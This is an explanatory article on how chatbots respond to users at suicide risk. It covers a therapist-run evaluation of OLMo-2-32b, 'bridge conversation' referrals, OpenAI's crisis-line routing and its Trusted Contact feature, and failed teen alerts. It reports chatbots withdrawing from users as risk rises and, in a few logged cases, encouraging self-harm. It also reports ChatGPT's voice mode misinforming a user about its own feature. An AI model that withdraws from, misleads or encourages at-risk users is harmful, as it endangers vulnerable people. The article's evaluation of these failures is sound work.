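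A chatbot can seem to withdraw from a user even without referring them elsewhere. In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2025), 43 American therapists and trainees played fictional clients in conversations with OLMo-2-32b, an openly available model. In each message, the client revealed one more risk factor, such as hopelessness or an earlier stay in a psychiatric hospital. The therapists then judged the model's 829 replies. The model became less likely to invite the client to keep talking as the risk factors mounted, and it often failed to acknowledge the risk directly.

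Judd and colleagues point out that the model's retreat is the opposite of good clinical practice. Asking patients about suicide doesn't put the idea into their heads and may reduce suicidal thoughts. A user might take the retreat as abandonment or stigma and be slower to tell a person. But every message added a risk factor and also made the conversation longer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The model might issue fewer invitations late in any long conversation. Judd's team also tested only one model, and ChatGPT may behave differently.

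A chatbot can make a referral without ending the conversation. Ajmani's team recommends "bridge conversations", in which the chatbot helps the user prepare to contact someone. One advocate they interviewed suggested asking whether the user has a person or place to turn to for support the next day. The chatbot might then help the user decide what to say, which could help someone who fears being a burden more than a phone number would. This gradual approach suits a person who is safe for the night. Someone in immediate danger needs the emergency contact at the start of a short reply, with an invitation to keep talking while they use it.

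Moore and colleagues found 69 messages expressing suicidal thoughts in the chat logs of 19 harmed users. The chatbots often acknowledged the user's feelings, but in a few cases they encouraged self-harm. One of the 19 users died by suicide while messaging a chatbot.

### Crisis lines, alerts and trusted contacts

OpenAI trains ChatGPT to direct people who express suicidal intent to the 988 lifeline in the United States, Samaritans in the United Kingdom, and a directory of helplines elsewhere. In October 2025, the company estimated that an update had cut the share of replies about suicide and self-harm that fell short of its standards by 65%. OpenAI later let ChatGPT carry short safety summaries between conversations to help it detect warning signs that build up over time. In the company's tests, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%. Neither figure measures whether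 users went on to contact anyone for help.

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a more direct route to human help. An adult user chooses another adult as their contact, and that person must accept the role within a week. If automated monitoring later detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case and decide whether to send an alert. OpenAI aims to complete this review within an hour. In the alert, OpenAI tells the contact in general terms that self-harm came up and asks them to check in, but includes nothing the user wrote.

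The feature works only for people who set it up in advance. According to NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter and several colleagues used ChatGPT but had never seen the feature mentioned. A producer who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When she asked the voice version about it, it first suggested that she was thinking of another app. OpenAI reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

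A hypothetical example shows why enrolment matters so much. Suppose 100 of 1,000 users who reach a crisis have named a contact. The monitoring detects 80 of these users, and the reviewers send alerts about 60. At most 60 of the 1,000 hear from someone because of the feature. Even if the monitoring and the reviewers missed nobody, at most 100 would. Without any improvement in detection, doubling enrolment would raise the maximum from 60 to 120.

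Specialists are divided on how many people it could help. Ursula Whiteside, who runs a suicide prevention non-profit, held focus groups with people who had experienced suicidal thoughts or survived an attempt. Participants wanted a way to choose someone in advance, while they were thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, thinks people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts may be reluctant to sign up, because many believe they are a burden to others. Alerts might also make some users say less to the chatbot, especially those who fear losing control of what happens next. That risk is probably smaller than with compulsory alerts, because users choose whether to enrol and whom to name.

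Teenagers have a separate system, in which parents who link their account to their child's can receive alerts about acute distress. In October 2026, *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered a report that these safeguards had failed. Common Sense Media also tested ChatGPT for Teens that month and called it an unacceptable risk (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*). Such tests can show that an alert was never sent, but OpenAI doesn't report in its announcements how many alerts reach a parent or trusted contact, how many of those people check in, or how many users call a helpline after ChatGPT suggests one.
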